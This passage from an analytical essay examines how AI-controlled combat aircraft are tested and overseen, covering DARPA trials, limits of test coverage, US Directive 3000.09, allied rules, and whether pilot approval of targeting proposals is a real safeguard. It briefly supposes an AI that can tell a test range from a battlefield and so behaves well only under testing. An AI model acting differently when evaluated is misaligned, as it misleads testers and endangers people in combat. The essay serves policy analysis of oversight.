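DARPA next plans to test several AI agents in the VENOM aircraft, then to fly several aircraft together in more complex scenarios. Brigadier General James Valpiani, who managed the programme until July, said "many hard questions remain" about how well combat AI performs and how far people can trust it. DARPA's announcement shows that the test equipment works but doesn't include the number of times the pilots had to take back control, the figure an assessor would most want.

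Tests with a safety pilot also make late takeovers look easier than they will be with a CCA. The safety pilot in the F-16 feels the aircraft move and can see out of its cockpit. A fighter pilot directing a CCA has neither advantage, and may be looking elsewhere when the CCA makes a mistake. To test whether pilots approve proposals without reading them, testers would need a second pilot in another fighter to direct the F-16 as if it were a CCA and judge its proposals in flight, where glare, vibration and hard turns might lower the share of wrong proposals that pilots catch.

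In the final stage, the same software flies the aircraft with nobody aboard, over a range cleared of people. It can start with formation flying and digital targets, then assess real lorries and mock launchers on the ground while the aircraft carries no live weapons, and finally fire a missile at a target. Testers should write down what the aircraft has to achieve in each step before it moves to the next. If the supplier changes the software between stages, testers have to repeat any tests whose results the change could affect, including the simulator trial with pilots.

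### What testing leaves uncovered

Even a very large number of tests covers only a small part of what an aircraft might meet. Suppose testers list ten conditions, such as cloud, fuel and jamming, and give each only five settings. That makes 5¹⁰, or about 9.8 million, combinations. At 1,000 simulated flights an hour, running each combination once would take more than a year. The tests would still leave out conditions nobody thought of and differences in the order of events.

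Engineers can sometimes reason about cases they haven't tested. If a steel bracket holds 100 kilograms and 200 kilograms, it will almost certainly hold 150. This kind of reasoning is less reliable for learned software, because a small change in a picture can change the label the software gives it. Testers also can't easily rule out rare failures by flying more. To be 95% confident that a serious failure happens less than once in 10,000 flights, they would need about 30,000 flights without one, all with the same software and in conditions like those the aircraft would face in war.

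A general system is even harder to test. People can give it an order in almost any words, and it can respond with a plan that no tester has considered. If it can tell a test range from a battlefield, its good behaviour on the range is weaker evidence of how it will behave in combat. An enemy will also look for situations that testers missed.

Fixed limits help with this problem because they work whatever the cause. A separate program can keep the aircraft inside a block of airspace and above a minimum height, even if a bad sensor, a misunderstood order or a plan nobody foresaw would take it outside those limits. For weapons, a physical switch can prevent a launch until the aircraft reaches the range, and each permission to fire can be limited to one shot at one target within a short time.

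Geographic limits don't prevent harm inside the boundary, such as an attack on the wrong vehicle. A missile fired just inside the boundary can also land outside it, so the area where the aircraft may fire has to be smaller than the area where it may fly. A strict limit may itself be dangerous, because an aircraft that always turns back at the edge of its airspace could turn into the path of a missile chasing it.

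### What the rules on human judgement require

The main American rule is Directive 3000.09, which the Department of Defense issued in 2012 and last revised in January 2023. The department has also used the name Department of War since September 2025 (Congressional Research Service, 2026). According to the Department of War, designers must build weapons that let commanders and operators apply "appropriate levels of human judgment" when using force, and that perform well under realistic conditions.

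The directive doesn't require a person to approve each attack, and "appropriate" has no fixed meaning. Just Security's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* cites a 2016 American statement to the United Nations that the phrase was deliberately vague, because the right amount of judgement depends on the situation. The vagueness is reasonable, since a ship's defence against incoming missiles allows less time than a planned attack, but it gives testers nothing to measure.

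The directive calls a weapon semi-autonomous if it can engage only targets, or specific groups of targets, that an operator has selected. An autonomous weapon can select and engage targets by itself once someone activates it. A CCA that fires only at targets a pilot has approved would count as semi-autonomous, and if it has no autonomous mode, it would be exempt from the directive's special review by senior officials. Neither the category nor the exemption depends on how carefully the pilot checks the targets, so the pilot who approves everything unread would not change either.

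Officials can waive even the special review "in cases of urgent military need", and a Pentagon spokesperson reportedly said in 2019 that no weapon had yet been required to undergo it (Human Rights Watch, 2023).

Selecting a group of targets can also leave much of the decision to software. In an example from Just Security, a commander sends a swarm of drones against a particular formation of tanks that reconnaissance spotted 20 minutes earlier. By the time the drones arrive, the tanks have scattered, and it is unclear whether the drones may hunt for them one by one. A CCA sent after a group of launchers could face the same problem.

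These rules may soon change. NSPM-11, signed on June 5, 2026, required the department to update the directive within 90 days and review it every year after that. The deadline passed on September 3, but the department does not appear to have published a revision, so assessors must still use the 2023 text. In a letter to the defence secretary, Senator Gallego (2026) asked how the department would protect people if the new version shortened testing or reduced commanders' ability to exercise judgement. A requirement that quotes the directive therefore needs its own review date.

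Congress may add more detailed rules. In June 2026 a Senate committee approved a draft defence bill that would require that operators be able to supervise autonomous weapons, intervene and take manual control, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026). The military would also have to record how its systems selected targets and keep a central collection of failures and near misses. Assessors could use both to check their lists of risks. But the draft would give much of the testing to an office whose budget the Pentagon proposed to cut by two-thirds.

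British and NATO rules use similarly flexible language. The Cove, an Australian Army website, quotes the British standard as "appropriate human oversight" and NATO's principles as "appropriate levels of judgment and care". A case study in the European Defence Agency's *Trustworthiness for AI in Defence* (2025) is more useful to a designer, though it is not binding. In it, an operator sends an armed drone towards an enemy vehicle, but the radio link fails when the drone is still several hundred metres away, and the drone finishes the attack by itself. Because nobody can call off the attack, the paper concludes that keeping a human in the loop seems impossible in this case. It recommends settling the rules and recovery actions beforehand, which it calls "human-before-the-loop".

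Government experts at the United Nations have discussed autonomous weapons for about a decade. The UN's New Agenda for Peace called for a binding ban on fully autonomous weapons by 2026, but Just Security reported in July that the main goals remained unmet, partly because countries disagree about definitions. In September 2025, forty-two states told the expert group that they were ready to negotiate from its draft text.

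### Whether the human decision is a real safeguard

Ray Ramos led a US Army Ranger platoon in Afghanistan. In 2009, after twenty hours of fighting, radio intercepts and reports from his snipers and machine gunners all seemed to show the enemy closing in. He authorised his men to fire, and two Rangers were wounded. Despite this mistake, Ramos (2026) argues in *We Shot the Wrong People* that judging people's intentions in close combat needs a human being, although software might have helped by pointing out contradictions. He also told his commander at once that the decision and the responsibility were his, which software could not have done.

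His example also shows that a human decision helps little when all the evidence supports the same wrong conclusion. He accepts that autonomous weapons may work at high altitude, where he thinks sensors can easily tell targets apart. That concession goes too far, since the Patriot batteries in 2003 and the *Vincennes* in 1988 shot down the wrong aircraft in the open sky. A CCA attacking vehicles in an inhabited valley would still face many of the ambiguities that worry him about ground combat.

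A better argument for requiring approval is that it limits how often software can repeat a mistake. Suppose an update makes CCAs mistake every lorry for a launcher. A pilot who catches only half of the wrong proposals has a seven in eight chance of catching at least one of the first three, and can then recall all the aircraft. Without the pilot, the aircraft might attack forty lorries before anyone understood what was happening. The argument is weaker if the pilot misreads the pictures in the same way each time.

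The main argument against relying on approval is that people may not have time to check each proposal. At a hearing in Washington in September 2026, critics warned that AI could select targets faster than people can authenticate them (Oliverio, 2026, *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn*). If eight CCAs each sent one proposal a minute, the pilot would have 7.5 seconds for each, with no time left to fly. Before training, aircrew in Hurault's experiment did little better than guessing when given ten seconds. A commander could slow the proposals down, but an enemy whose software didn't need approval might then fire first.

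Experiments can settle much of this dispute, for one aircraft and one kind of mission at a time. Pilots' approval is a safeguard if they catch nine wrong proposals in ten at the speed of a real fight, but if they catch only two, it is close to a formality and the air force should not count it as a control. The air force could then slow the aircraft down or have a commander limit the area, the time and the kinds of target in advance. Deciding in advance is easier to defend for a warship alone at sea than for a launcher beside a village road, where a school bus may arrive after the commander has decided.
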